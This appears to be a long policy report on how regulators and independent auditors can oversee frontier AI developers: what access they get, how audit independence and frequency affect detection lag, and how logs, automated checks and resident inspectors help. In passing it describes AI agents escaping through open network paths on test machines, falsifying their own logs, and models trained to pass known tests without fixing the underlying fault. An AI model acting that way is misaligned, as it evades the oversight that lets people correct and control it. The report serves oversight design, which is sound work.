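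Back-checks are harder to transfer to AI audits. A technician can measure the smoke from the same chimney again and compare the result with a legal limit. A second team can also rerun an evaluation or try the network connection on a test machine. But if two teams disagree about whether a framework is adequate, that does not prove either was dishonest. A regulator could start by back-checking the parts of an audit that have a clear answer. Even so, with only ten audits a year, it would take a long time to see whether a particular auditor was too lenient.

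Developers can also put pressure on auditors by controlling access to their models. Evaluators today depend on developers' goodwill for that access, so paying auditors from a central fund would help less if companies could still shut out an auditor they disliked. Personal ties are another concern, because many AI experts have worked for a developer and own shares in it. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit. They would let recent employees help with narrow technical tasks, since excluding them completely could leave too few people to do the work.

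Auditors of AI developers may behave better than those in Gujarat because they work in public view, and a nonprofit research group may care more about its reputation than about one contract. But Arthur Andersen also had a reputation to protect, and it still approved false accounts at Enron and WorldCom. The Gujarat experiment also changed how auditors were chosen, how they were paid and how their work was checked all at once, so it gives little guidance on which reform a government should adopt if it can manage only one.

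### Public or private auditors

Governments could avoid the problem of client fees by doing the audits themselves. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), presented at the AI ethics conference AIES, compares nine audit regimes in other industries to work out who should do what. It recommends that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical model tests, especially those that require access to a model's inner workings, because these tests involve sensitive information and mistakes could have serious consequences. Private firms, overseen by public officials, could handle tests that need only ordinary access to a model, as well as audits of governance and security, which they already do in other industries.

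Brundage and colleagues prefer a system in which private auditors do most of the auditing and governments set the rules, accredit the auditors and punish negligence. They argue that governments struggle to hire enough experts and keep up with new models, and that private auditing spreads power over AI among more institutions. Some co-authors work for organizations that would do such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have experience of auditing but also a stake in who does it.

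Both proposals combine private auditors with public oversight. They differ mainly on whether governments can build enough expertise to run the deepest tests. Stein and colleagues estimate that auditing might require hundreds of public employees in a jurisdiction as large as the EU or the United States. The teams that oversee AI safety in New York and Brussels are still far smaller, so private auditors will probably have to do most of the auditing for the next few years.

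How the work is divided between public staff and private auditors also affects what officials learn. Poor isolation of test machines is a governance and security issue, so both proposals would leave it mainly to private auditors. Officials would then need a rule requiring auditors to report serious findings, whereas public staff who examined the machines themselves would see the problem immediately.

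Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors", modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created after the Enron scandal. The new body would set standards, inspect audits and have the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It could also do the back-checks that the Gujarat experiment relied on, although it would compete with auditors and developers for the same few experts.

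### Standards and false assurance

AI companies disagree about compulsory audits. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that it would make private firms reach "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. The American Innovators Network, another trade group, called audits an "expensive requirement" for startups, according to Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026). TechNet's objection is more serious than the complaint about startups, which is weak because the requirement applies only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

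The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its 2025 report on third-party assessments treats them as a supplement to a developer's own work, for example to confirm internal results, stress-test safeguards or provide missing expertise. This is a sensible way to improve a company's safety work, but it gives the developer a large say in what outsiders examine, and a regulator would often most like them to examine areas where the company sees no need.

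Critics of the Accord argue that a weak audit can be worse than none, because people who see a favorable report may stop asking questions. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the Accord does not define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore claim to have kept the same promise after very different audits. Desai also says a firm's objectivity deserves scrutiny if it helped design the controls it reviews. This concern could apply to Goodfire, which will help OpenAI debug its models and regards the company's own researchers as its main audience.

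Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) adds that rules would protect careful auditors from competitors who undercut them by doing less. Both articles come from people in the auditing business, who would gain from a market that favors accredited firms. Their argument is still plausible, because in Gujarat's audit market an auditor who reported the truth risked losing the client to one who did not.

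Representative Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois bill in the House, replied that specialist firms and large accounting firms could already do the work. Legislators also amended the bill to clarify the auditors' qualifications and what an audit should include. This answers part of TechNet's objection, but there may still be no agreed way to test an AI agent when the audits start. Krywko notes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

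Waiting for perfect standards would delay checks that auditors can already do, such as whether a test machine reaches the internet or whether a company ran the tests it promised. It could also delay the standards themselves, since those for harder questions may develop only through practice. For the first years, regulators could reasonably require firm conclusions only on points that auditors can already check, and require auditors to state prominently in every report what they did not examine. An official could then see, for example, that nobody had looked at the test machines, and ask about them.

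The Accord's timetable leaves little time for this kind of preparation. Its signatories are due to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026, but they have until January 31, 2027, to put minimum standards for their internal controls in place. The first auditors may therefore be under contract before the companies have decided what those controls should achieve.

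## What auditors and regulators are allowed to see

The auditors that the Accord's signatories are hiring can check only what the companies let them see. So far, developers have mostly let outsiders send questions to a model and read its answers. Outsiders can learn a lot about the model this way, but almost nothing about the machines the company tests it on.

### Levels of access

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) classify access to AI models using a scheme from software testing. With black-box access, outsiders can send inputs to a model and study its outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals, such as the probability it gave to each possible next word. White-box access covers everything inside the model, including the weights and the activations (the numbers it computes while working on an input), and lets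 outsiders retrain it. Casper and colleagues also coined the term "outside-the-box" access for information about how the company built and deployed the model, such as source code, training data and internal test results. Brundage and colleagues add governance records, records of how the company allocates computing power, and interviews with staff.

| Access | What outsiders can do | An unsafe practice it can reveal | An unsafe practice it cannot reveal |
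|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only (black-box) | Send inputs and read outputs | Releasing a model whose safeguards fail against well-known tricks | Leaving test machines open to the internet |
| Partial internals (grey-box) | Also see probabilities and some activations, and sometimes retrain the model on their own examples | Rating a model as harmless because it refuses dangerous tasks, when a little retraining would make it do them | Dropping a test after a bad result |
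| Full weights and activations (white-box) | Study and change any part of the model | Training a model to pass known tests without fixing the underlying fault | Using a model inside the company without reporting it |
| Records, logs and staff (outside-the-box, in the wider sense) | Read settings, alerts and internal reports, and question employees | Closing safety alerts without investigating them | Relying on tests too weak to find a dangerous ability, which someone would have to test the model again to discover |

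Researchers define white-box and grey-box access differently. Casper and colleagues count retraining as white-box access, while *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts most of it as grey-box. Because the labels are ambiguous, readers of an audit need a list of what the auditors could do.

Casper and colleagues argue that queries can prove a model has a flaw but cannot prove it has none, because the number of possible inputs is practically unlimited. If a model gives dangerous instructions in response to one in 10,000 of the prompts a tester might try, a tester who sends 3,000 random prompts has about a 74% chance of missing the problem (0.9999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74). Testers with white-box access don't have to rely on random prompts, because they can calculate which changes to a prompt bring the model closer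 to failing. They can also look inside the model for signs of a particular ability, although Casper and colleagues admit these methods are still imperfect.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any informative audit needs at least black-box access, which lets auditors query the system. Queries give concrete evidence about the system, are easy to repeat, and carry less risk for the company than deeper access would. The paper leaves open when auditors need more than this. To find unsafe practices, they nearly always need more, usually evidence from outside the model.

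The EU code requires companies to give external evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define "appropriate". Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels. AL1 lets evaluators query the model and gives them minimal information, which might suit a minor update. AL2 gives them access to some of the model's internals and substantial information, for a model with a significant jump in ability. AL3 gives them full access to the model's internals and comprehensive information, for cases such as a release decision that depends on their results.

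The information covers training data, the model's deployment settings, the company's own tests, and its safeguards. Even the AL3 list leaves out the network settings of test machines and the company's alert logs, though it includes transcripts of some internal tests, which might happen to show an agent contacting an outside address. Leaving out the settings and logs is reasonable in a paper about testing dangerous capabilities, but a regulator that used these levels as its only standard for access could miss badly isolated test machines.

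### Where unsafe practices leave traces

A model's weights are the same whether or not the machine running it is connected to the internet. If an evaluator asks the model to fetch a web page, the result depends on the evaluator's own connection, so it doesn't show whether the machines the company uses for internal tests can reach the internet. If one of them could, this would show up in the firewall settings, in a log of outgoing connections, or when someone tried to connect from that machine. An engineer could then explain how long the connection had been open and which other machines had the same settings.

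Evidence that staff ignore alerts is also found outside the model. A developer may have good software for flagging suspicious behavior by its agents, but outsiders need a record of who opened each alert, and when, to know whether anyone reads them. If the software raised 600 alerts in a month and staff closed 540 of them within ten seconds, an auditor would suspect that nobody had looked. There might be an innocent explanation, such as a known fault that produces hundreds of false alarms, so the auditor would need to talk to the staff as well as read the log.

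Internal deployment is even harder to see from outside. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, says that frontier companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before releasing them. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was available inside the company for at least six weeks before its announcement. If a company began using a model like this just after sending California a quarterly summary, the model would be public about seven weeks before the next summary was due. Usage logs, lists of staff with access and records of computing power could show that the company was already using the model.

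Records can also be missing because a company deleted them or never collected them, and an AI agent can falsify its own logs, as OpenAI's agents did during the Hugging Face attack. Auditors can reduce this risk by comparing records from different sources, such as the company's connection log and one kept by its cloud provider.

### What the Commission can demand under Article 92

The European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model without the company's invitation on two grounds, according to the Commission's *Article 92* page. It can check whether a company is complying with the AI Act if a formal request for information has not produced enough evidence. It can also investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises it. In both cases, it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

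A request for access must state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, and the fines for refusing. Before sending one, the Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal tests, safeguards and procedures. Officials could easily ask about test machines then. But the fines mentioned in Article 92 are for failing to provide access, so a company could probably give vague answers at this stage without much risk.

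Article 92 mentions access through interfaces, other technical means and source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) goes much further. It took effect on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Conduct of Evaluations and Proceedings* (2026), and lets the Commission ask for the model's weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access that the company gives its own employees. The Commission can also set minimum technical standards, such as how many queries the connection must handle. This is useful because an evaluator who can send only a few queries an hour may never get a statistically meaningful result.

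The Commission can make a company stop logging officials' access when this is necessary to protect the evaluation. This might matter because, as Casper and colleagues explain, a developer who knows the test questions can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying flaw. However, Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed access logs to guard against leaks. If a hacker stole an official's password, a company without such logs might not notice. The Commission could reduce this danger by keeping its own log and showing it to independent investigators after a suspected theft.

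It is less clear whether officials could use these powers to examine badly isolated test machines. The machines might count as infrastructure that hosts the model, and employee-level access might include their connection logs. But the power is to evaluate a *model*, and a company could argue that this doesn't require access to its test network. The Act's exemption for research and testing before release could also prevent such an examination.

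Officials have clearer powers to investigate finished products. Mondaq reports that the AI Office can interview people and inspect premises under Article 75a when it investigates certain AI systems, including those a developer builds on its own model. For general-purpose models, Mondaq describes only evaluations, corrective measures and requests for information. The Office might therefore be able to question engineers about a chatbot but not about the unreleased model they are testing for the next version. Extending the interview power to general-purpose models would probably do more to reveal unsafe practices than more access to weights would.

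ENISA got access to Mythos 5 through negotiation. According to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*, neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said which configuration the agency received, although versions with different safeguards can produce different results. A formal request under Article 92 would have to specify the components and conditions of access.

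### The Commission's plans for its own testing

Most leading organizations that independently test models before release are based outside the EU, according to the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). To depend less on them, the Commission plans to fund a European evaluation capacity, which it expects to be operational in 2027 (European Commission, *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Developers could use it as their independent evaluator under the EU code, and it would also support the AI Office's regulatory work. These roles might conflict, because developers may choose another evaluator if they expect this one to pass everything on to the regulator.

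By the end of 2026, ENISA and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, are also due to build a secure platform for testing AI in cybersecurity work. Hospitals, power companies and public authorities could use it to test how well a model defends a simulated network. According to the plan, the platform is not meant to check whether models comply with the AI Act.

In September 2026, the Commission said it was building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself, according to the German trade publication etailment, which cited a report by Heise. It gave no details, so these may be the facilities in the action plan or additional ones. Either way, a European laboratory would let officials run tests without the developer watching. But officials would not learn how the developer runs its own tests, because an agent that stays contained in the European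 laboratory may also be running on a badly isolated machine at the developer.

### Why companies refuse access

Developers' most serious worry is that someone will steal the weights, because a thief could run the model and strip out its safeguards. Keeping the weights on the company's servers does not fully prevent this. Casper and colleagues explain that outsiders could reconstruct weights from certain combinations of internal data, but that sharing a small subset of the weights is unlikely to be dangerous. Researchers have also worked out details of models' size and design from the probabilities the models return.

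Companies also want to protect trade secrets, and an evaluator who works for several developers could carry know-how from one to another, even unintentionally. Casper and colleagues reply that employees may be a greater risk, because developers regularly recruit from each other. They also note that Google, lobbying on a draft of the AI Act in 2021, claimed there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code. They call this claim unsubstantiated.

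Charnock and colleagues mention that companies' reputations could also suffer if worrying behavior by a model became public. A regulator should give little weight to this concern, because finding such behavior is one of the reasons for the evaluation.

A regulator that stores secrets from every major developer would attract hackers, who could steal them all in a single breach. The Commission has said little publicly about how it would protect this material. Officials can limit the danger by reading documents at the company and keeping only their notes.

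Sometimes a government causes the refusal, as when the White House reportedly asked for new models to be kept from British testers. Better security at the British institute would not have removed that obstacle.

The risk of theft is a strong reason not to hand over weights, but a much weaker reason not to show an official the alert log. Details of a company's network could help an attacker, so officials should handle them carefully, but the company can close a security gap once it knows about it, whereas it cannot take back stolen weights. Regulators can therefore often look for unsafe practices without the material that companies have the best reason to protect.

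### Reading rooms, remote access and vetted staff

The simplest way to protect sensitive material is to have outsiders view it at the developer's offices. Charnock and colleagues describe arrangements from other industries, such as on-site reading rooms, escorts for visitors and background checks. Casper and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose more than 300 inspectors, from about 80 countries, visit nuclear facilities. Visits also make it easier to find unsafe practices, because an official who notices something odd in a log can ask an engineer about it in person.

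Visits would probably take up a small share of a regulator's staff time. If two officials each spent 20 working days at each of six developers twice a year, they would need 480 working days a year, or a little over two full-time jobs. The Next Web reports that the AI Office began enforcement with a team of 36, so the visits would take about 6% of the team's working time, not counting travel. Recruiting two people who can read a frontier developer's network settings may be harder than funding their salaries.

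Remote access saves travel and can work well for studying a model. A company can build an interface that runs an auditor's analysis on the real weights and returns only the results, which Casper and colleagues call "de facto" white-box access. It can also give auditors a mock model and mock data for writing their tests, then run the submitted tests on the real ones. Designing an interface that is both flexible and secure is still a research problem. Secure enclaves, which process data in protected hardware, can also let outsiders analyze sensitive material without seeing it, but Charnock and colleagues say that current versions require all parties to be online at the same time. Companies can already use more ordinary precautions, such as temporary accounts that expire automatically.

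Brundage and colleagues suggest using AI to summarize or analyze material that is too sensitive to share. For example, an AI system could search years of internal messages for discussions of network access and report what it found without revealing anything else. This would be much cheaper than having people read all the messages, but the auditors would need a way to check that the system hadn't missed an important one.

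Vetting staff protects secrets but shrinks an already small pool of experts. Under the implementing regulation, experts who evaluate models for the Commission must have suitable security procedures and declare their interests. The Commission also has to consider any contracts they have had with a developer in at least the previous 12 months. This could affect many of the best candidates, such as the four evaluators that signed agreements with OpenAI in November, although such ties do not automatically exclude anyone. Developers may object to an expert but must give reasons.

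Developers' staff also have to spend time setting up accounts, preparing documents and escorting visitors. Charnock and colleagues recommend a single contact person and standard terms, so that companies and evaluators don't have to negotiate everything from scratch, as Anthropic and the EU had to for months over Mythos. Brundage and colleagues note that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and the security firms they hire to attack their networks. The need for secrecy therefore justifies controlling access carefully, but rarely refusing it.

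### Time, confidentiality and publication

Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had only about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, far less than the 20 business days in the EU code. With three weeks or less, evaluators can usually find obvious problems but have no time to design new methods or repeat failed tests. But if access lasts longer, the developer may change the model so much in the meantime that the results no longer apply to the version it releases.

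Confidentiality agreements can keep regulators from learning what auditors find. If an auditor finds an open path on a test machine, for example, a strict agreement might prevent the auditor from telling anyone outside the company. A rule requiring auditors to report serious findings to officials would therefore have to override such agreements. Experts appointed by the Commission don't face this problem, because they must make what they learn available to the Commission while otherwise keeping it confidential.

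A company that reviews a draft report may ask for cuts as well as corrections. Removing details that would help an attacker is reasonable, but readers of the final report often can't tell why something is missing. One remedy is to let evaluators see the full material and state publicly whether they think each redaction was justified.

Researchers who have no contract with a developer may have to break its terms of use to test whether a model's safeguards work, and the company could close their accounts or sue them. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research. This policy does not stop a company from suing, and testing whether a model gives dangerous advice may not count as security research.

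Brundage and colleagues want governments and developers to create "safe harbors" to protect good-faith safety research and auditing, as long as the researchers follow established best practices. The protection would have to be narrow enough that someone remains liable if a careless test causes harm. Safe harbors would mainly help people who can only query a released model, and those people are more likely to find weak safeguards than badly isolated test machines.

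### An external review that lists its access

In 2026, METR reviewed the section on the dangers of automating AI research in a risk report that Anthropic had published in February. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists material that Anthropic provided, including a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. The reviewers also try to mark each place where their conclusions depend on non-public evidence, and they address redactions in a separate section. These disclosures make it easier for readers to judge how far to trust the review.

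The internal review and the answers are still Anthropic's own account. METR also notes that the report relies substantially on non-public evidence, including the company's internal tests and its monitoring for signs that AI is speeding up its research. The reviewers could use the answers to find gaps in Anthropic's reasoning, but they could not tell from the answers alone whether the monitoring had missed something.

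METR received less information in an earlier evaluation of an OpenAI model. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI gave METR an attestation that its findings did not contradict the company's internal results, and they class such attestations as minimal disclosure. An evaluator cannot learn from such an attestation which tests the company ran or how well it ran them. An official who reads that an evaluator received only an attestation knows to ask the company for the results.

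## How often audits happen and whether they are announced

Illinois will require audits only once a year. Even auditors who can see every log and setting can't detect unsafe practices between audits, so a company that began testing agents on badly isolated machines just after one audit could continue for about a year before a regulator could learn of it from the next.

### The expected lag

Suppose audits take place every T months, each one finds a continuing unsafe practice with probability s, and the finding takes r months to reach the regulator. If the practice starts at a random point between two audits, the next audit is on average T/2 months away. If the auditors miss the practice, it continues for another T months until they return. On average it takes 1/s audits to find it, so it survives 1/s − 1 of them, which adds T(1/s − 1) months. The expected detection lag is therefore:

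T/2 + T(1/s − 1) + r = T/s − T/2 + r

If each annual audit has a 50% chance of finding an unsafe practice, and reporting it takes two months, the regulator learns of the practice an average of 24 − 6 + 2 = 20 months after it starts. With quarterly audits of the same quality, the average is 6 − 1.5 + 2 = 6.5 months.

The values of s and r are guesses, because there have been too few audits of AI developers to measure either. But the formula helps to compare ways of spending an audit budget. A perfect annual audit (s = 1) would still have a lag of 8 months, which is longer than the lag with four audits a year that each miss half of what they look for. With quarterly audits, the lag would be shorter than 20 months even if each audit had only a 16% chance of finding the practice. Four quick checks of the most important settings may therefore warn a regulator sooner than one thorough review.

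This holds only if each audit has an independent chance of finding the problem. Suppose instead that s is 0.5 because half of all unsafe practices leave no trace that the auditors' methods can detect. Annual audits would then uncover the detectable half after 8 months on average. Quarterly audits would cut that to 3.5 months but would still miss the other half. Changing the methods or the auditors between audits would help more than auditing more often.

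Faster reporting shortens the lag by a larger proportion when audits are frequent. If auditors had to tell officials about serious findings within days, without waiting for the final report, the lag would fall from 20 months to about 18 with annual audits and from 6.5 months to about 4.5 with quarterly ones.

### Practices and events that end before the audit

Some unsafe practices stop before anyone finds them. If a practice lasts d months and audits happen every T months, where d is less than T, the probability that it is under way during an audit is d/T. Auditors therefore catch it in progress with probability s × d/T, where s is the probability that an audit detects a practice that is under way. For a two-month practice, annual audits and s = 0.5, this is 0.5 × 2/12, or about 8%.

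The table uses the same assumptions (s = 0.5 and r = 2) and treats each audit as taking place on a single day.

| Time between audits | Expected lag for a continuing practice | Chance of catching a two-month practice in progress | Chance of catching a three-day event in progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 20 months | 8% | 0.4% |
| 6 months | 11 months | 17% | 0.8% |
| 3 months | 6.5 months | 33% | 1.6% |
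| 1 month | 3.5 months | 75% | 5% |

Audits can find standing conditions, such as a network path that nobody has closed, but they hardly ever catch an event that lasts a few days. An audit may take two months, so an annual one would overlap with about one three-day event in six. Even then, the auditors would have to be looking at the right machine on the right day. This is an argument for keeping inspectors inside the company permanently.

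In the earlier example, the network path was open for a month before an agent escaped. An annual audit would have about a 4% chance of finding the path during that month, and a quarterly audit about 17%. Even if an audit found it, a report that took two months would reach the regulator after the escape.

Auditors can also examine old logs. In December, they could establish how an agent escaped in July and which machines it used. If those machines were still open, the company could prevent another escape, though the audit would have come too late to warn anyone of the first. The logs must also still exist. If a company deletes its connection logs after 90 days, auditors who come once a year can examine only about a quarter of the year's activity. The simplest remedy is to require companies to keep logs for at least the time between audits plus the time an audit takes.

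### The pace of AI development

A lag of 20 months is long compared with how quickly developers replace their models. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that a major model comes out roughly every 110 days. At that rate, five or six would appear during a 20-month lag and nearly two during a 6.5-month lag.

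The models also become able to work alone for longer. Researchers measure this by a model's task horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half its attempts. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says the horizon has been doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, it would grow about threefold in 6.5 months and 32-fold in 20. A company could set up its test machines for agents that manage half-hour tasks and be running agents that manage 16-hour tasks on them before the regulator heard about the open path. The practice would be the same, but each agent would have far more opportunity to find and use the path. The trend may not hold, and METR, which developed the measure, warned in May 2026 that its current tasks give unreliable results above 16 hours.

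Gomez and colleagues expect audit findings about a model's behavior to go out of date fastest, because users find new ways around its safeguards and developers change its design. They expect findings about logging, access controls and monitoring to last longer, and findings about who may approve or stop a release to last longest. An annual audit is therefore better suited to checking how a company makes decisions than to checking its latest model. Test machines belong with logging and access controls in this scheme, but a finding that they are isolated may not last long, because an engineer can open a network path in a minute.

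### Fixed dates and random ones

A company that knows the date of an audit can prepare for it. Random dates make this harder, but they also increase the expected lag. If audits come at random with the same average frequency, the expected wait for the next one is T months at any moment, instead of T/2, because random dates leave some long gaps and a practice is more likely to begin in a long gap than in a short one. The expected lag rises to T/s + r, which is 26 months instead of 20 for annual audits and 8 instead of 6.5 for quarterly ones.

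Random dates are still better if developers can hide enough by preparing for an announced audit. If a surprise audit has a 50% chance of finding a practice, an announced one gives a shorter lag only if its chance is above 40%. If preparation cut the chance from 50% to 25%, the lag with announced annual audits would be 44 months.

A regulator can avoid most of the extra lag from random timing by choosing one random date in each calendar year. The expected lag is then about 20.5 months, only slightly longer than with fixed dates. But a company audited in February knows it won't be audited again until at least January, so the regulator would occasionally need to make a second visit in the same year.

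Economic theory gives some support to both periodic and random inspections. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) models a regulator who pays to inspect a firm that cares about its reputation. Periodic reviews work best if the regulator mainly wants information, and random inspections if it mainly wants to make the firm behave well. In the model in *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021), the regulator gets the most compliance by inspecting periodically and suspending inspections while the firm is reporting its own violations. An AI regulator could similarly postpone an audit for a developer that has reported an open path and is repairing it, as a small reward for candor.

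### What happens on the days without inspections

Air monitoring in American cities provides good evidence on predictable checks. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits particulate pollution, but to save money it has let many monitoring sites take measurements only every sixth day, on dates it publishes before the year begins. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to measure particulate pollution in the areas around 1,193 of these sites between 2001 and 2013. Pollution was 1.6% higher on days without monitoring, which is about as large as the average difference between weekdays and weekends.

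The gap was much larger than average when a county had the most to lose. It exceeded 7% if the county's pollution in the previous month was above the annual limit, and was close to zero if its air had recently been clean. Zou also found no gap around sites that took measurements every day, or around monitors that followed the six-day calendar but measured pollutants with no legal limit. After a site closed, pollution rose on its former monitoring days, which suggests that people had been reducing it on those days.

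Local governments probably contributed to this. On days when the monitors were running, they were 10% more likely to issue a public air-quality warning, which asks people to drive less and save energy.

More frequent monitoring seemed to help. At sites that took measurements every third day, the gap was below 0.3% and not statistically significant, although Zou cautions that sites can still game such a schedule. The EPA estimated in 1993 that moving to daily monitoring raised a site's annual cost from $21,000 to $41,000.

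Complying only during an audit could be easier for an AI company than for a polluted county. An engineer can close a network path for the week of the audit and reopen it afterwards, and managers can assign extra people to clear a backlog of alerts. But the company can hide only the problems it knows about, so an open path that nobody has noticed will still be there during an announced audit. Unannounced audits therefore matter most for catching practices that staff know are bad, such as closing alerts unread, and much less for catching honest mistakes.

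More frequent visits can be less effective if they are predictable. Chile bans the sale of Pacific hake, an overfished species, every September. In a randomized trial with the national fisheries service, Gonzalez Lira and Mobarak varied how often inspectors visited street markets and how predictable the visits were (*Enforcing Regulation under Illicit Adaptation*, 2018). They then sent people posing as shoppers to try to buy the fish. Many sellers had hidden it, or kept it on ice and claimed it had been caught in August. Unpredictable visits reduced the real supply much more than predictable ones. More frequent visits worked less well because sellers learned the inspectors' routine faster.

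An AI auditor who asked the same questions every quarter could teach a developer what to prepare in the same way. The value of s in the formula would then be lower, so the shorter interval might not reduce the lag.

### Choosing where to look

Inspectors also have to decide whom to inspect. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment that doubled the rate at which an Indian environmental regulator inspected one group of plants, with the extra inspections assigned at random. Compliance in that group improved only slightly, and the random inspections found fewer extreme polluters than the inspections officials chose themselves.

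When officials chose which plants to inspect, they concentrated on those they expected to be dirtiest. These might receive ten inspections a year, while half of the plants received less than one. From simulations using a model based on the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections chosen by officials reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. They also found that the regulator had poor information about pollution, so better monitoring would have reduced emissions further.

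This experiment randomized which plants to visit, whereas in Chile the timing of visits was random. A regulator can combine the two lessons by choosing targets on suspicion and keeping the dates secret. There are only about ten frontier developers, so each will get some attention anyway, and the regulator mostly has to choose where to look inside a company. If auditors can examine five of twenty test environments, they could pick four because of past incidents or staff complaints and the fifth at random, in case the real problem is somewhere nobody suspects.

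Fully unannounced audits are difficult at an AI company because auditors need accounts, security clearance and time with engineers, who may be away that day. European officials can't easily surprise a developer either, because a request for model access under Article 92 has to state a deadline. A practical compromise is to announce the week of the visit but choose which machines to inspect on arrival, so the company would have to fix all of them to prepare.

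Auditors can also ask for the history of changes to the network settings. If engineers closed twelve paths in the week after the company learned the audit date, the auditors should ask how long those paths had been open and check a month later whether they are still closed. Logs from the company's cloud provider could serve the same purpose as Zou's satellite data, because they cover the days when no auditor was there.

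### Audits triggered by events

Regulators can time audits around events as well as fixed dates. Brundage and colleagues propose extra reviews after major changes, such as a new release or a serious incident. They also want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding is valid, and the finding to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. For example, a finding that the test machines were isolated could expire as soon as someone changed their network settings.

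An audit triggered by a new model should probably start when staff begin using the model, since its release may come weeks or months later. The auditors would need a list of training runs and of the people with access to each model, and would have to check it against records of computing power. Otherwise a company could avoid an audit by calling a new model an update. A developer that released a major model every 110 days would face more than three of these audits a year, so each would have to concentrate on what had changed. Gomez and colleagues warn that audits of the model itself cause the most friction, because they can delay a release and may require the company to repeat its tests. Audits triggered by new models could also miss the badly isolated test machines if the company used the same machines for every model and the auditors looked only at what was new.

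A more selective rule would require an audit only once a model reaches a capability threshold, such as completing a certain share of a set of hacking tasks. This would save effort on models that pose little danger. But the company normally runs the tests and can delay the audit by testing late. It would need to test at fixed points during training and let someone outside the launch team score the results. Calendar dates are a poor way to set those points, because at the current rate the length of tasks that models can complete would nearly triple between tests six months apart. The rule should also count an unclear result as reaching the threshold, so that a company doesn't gain by running a weak test.

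Audits after an incident come too late to prevent it, but the auditors know where to look. The company would need to have auditors already under contract, with clearance and accounts set up, and to start preserving all relevant logs the day it discovers the incident. The audit should cover other machines with the same settings and reach back to the first sign of trouble. The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack had a narrower scope. Like reporting duties, these audits work only if the company discovers the incident.

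### Continuous automated checks

Software can test some settings all the time. A small program on every test machine could try to contact an outside address once an hour and send an alert if it got through. In the example, it would have sent an alert within about an hour of the mistake, a month before the agent escaped. With checks this frequent, almost all of the detection lag is the time people take to read the alert and pass it on.

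The company would first need a complete list of its machines, because the one most likely to be misconfigured may be one that an engineer set up in a hurry and never registered. The company would also need people to deal with false alarms. If it checked 1,000 machines every hour and one check in a thousand gave a false alarm, staff would have 24 to investigate every day, and they might start closing them unread. A regulator with a small team couldn't read every alert itself, but it could ask for any that the company had failed to resolve within a day, plus a monthly count of the rest.

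Someone also has to make sure the checks keep running. To test whether local governments in the United States switched off their pollution monitors when they expected bad air, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, compared the timing of shutdowns at more than 1,300 monitors with the governments' own air-quality alerts. They found clusters of suspicious shutdowns in 14 metropolitan areas. At an AI company, the results should go to a server that the testing team can't alter and the AI agents can't access, and a gap in the data should trigger an alert.

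Automated checks find only what someone has programmed them to look for. They can detect that a path is open or that an alert has gone unanswered for a week, but not whether a safety team approved a launch under pressure. Brundage and colleagues would use such checks for things that change quickly, such as system settings, and have people review governance and safety culture in depth at longer intervals.

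## Inspectors and evaluators stationed inside the company

Some industries supplement visits and automated checks with outsiders who work inside the company every day. These outsiders have desks, staff accounts and standing permission to attend meetings and read internal channels, so they can look into anything odd without first arranging a visit.

In the earlier example, the test machines had an open path to the internet for a month before an agent escaped. If an inspector inside the company checked the machines once a week, with a 10% chance of spotting the open path each time, the inspector would have about a 34% chance of finding it before the escape (1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34), compared with about 4% for an annual audit.

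The company also has less control over what the inspector learns. If an engineer asks in an internal channel why a test machine has downloaded a file from an outside website, the inspector can read the question before any manager decides whether officials should know. But an inspector whose duties don't include the test machines may never look at them or read that channel.

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

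The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, began stationing inspectors at power plants in the late 1970s and extended the program to every site after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. A plant normally has at least two inspectors. They walk through the buildings, sit in on planning meetings, watch operators in the control room and read the reports that staff write when equipment malfunctions.
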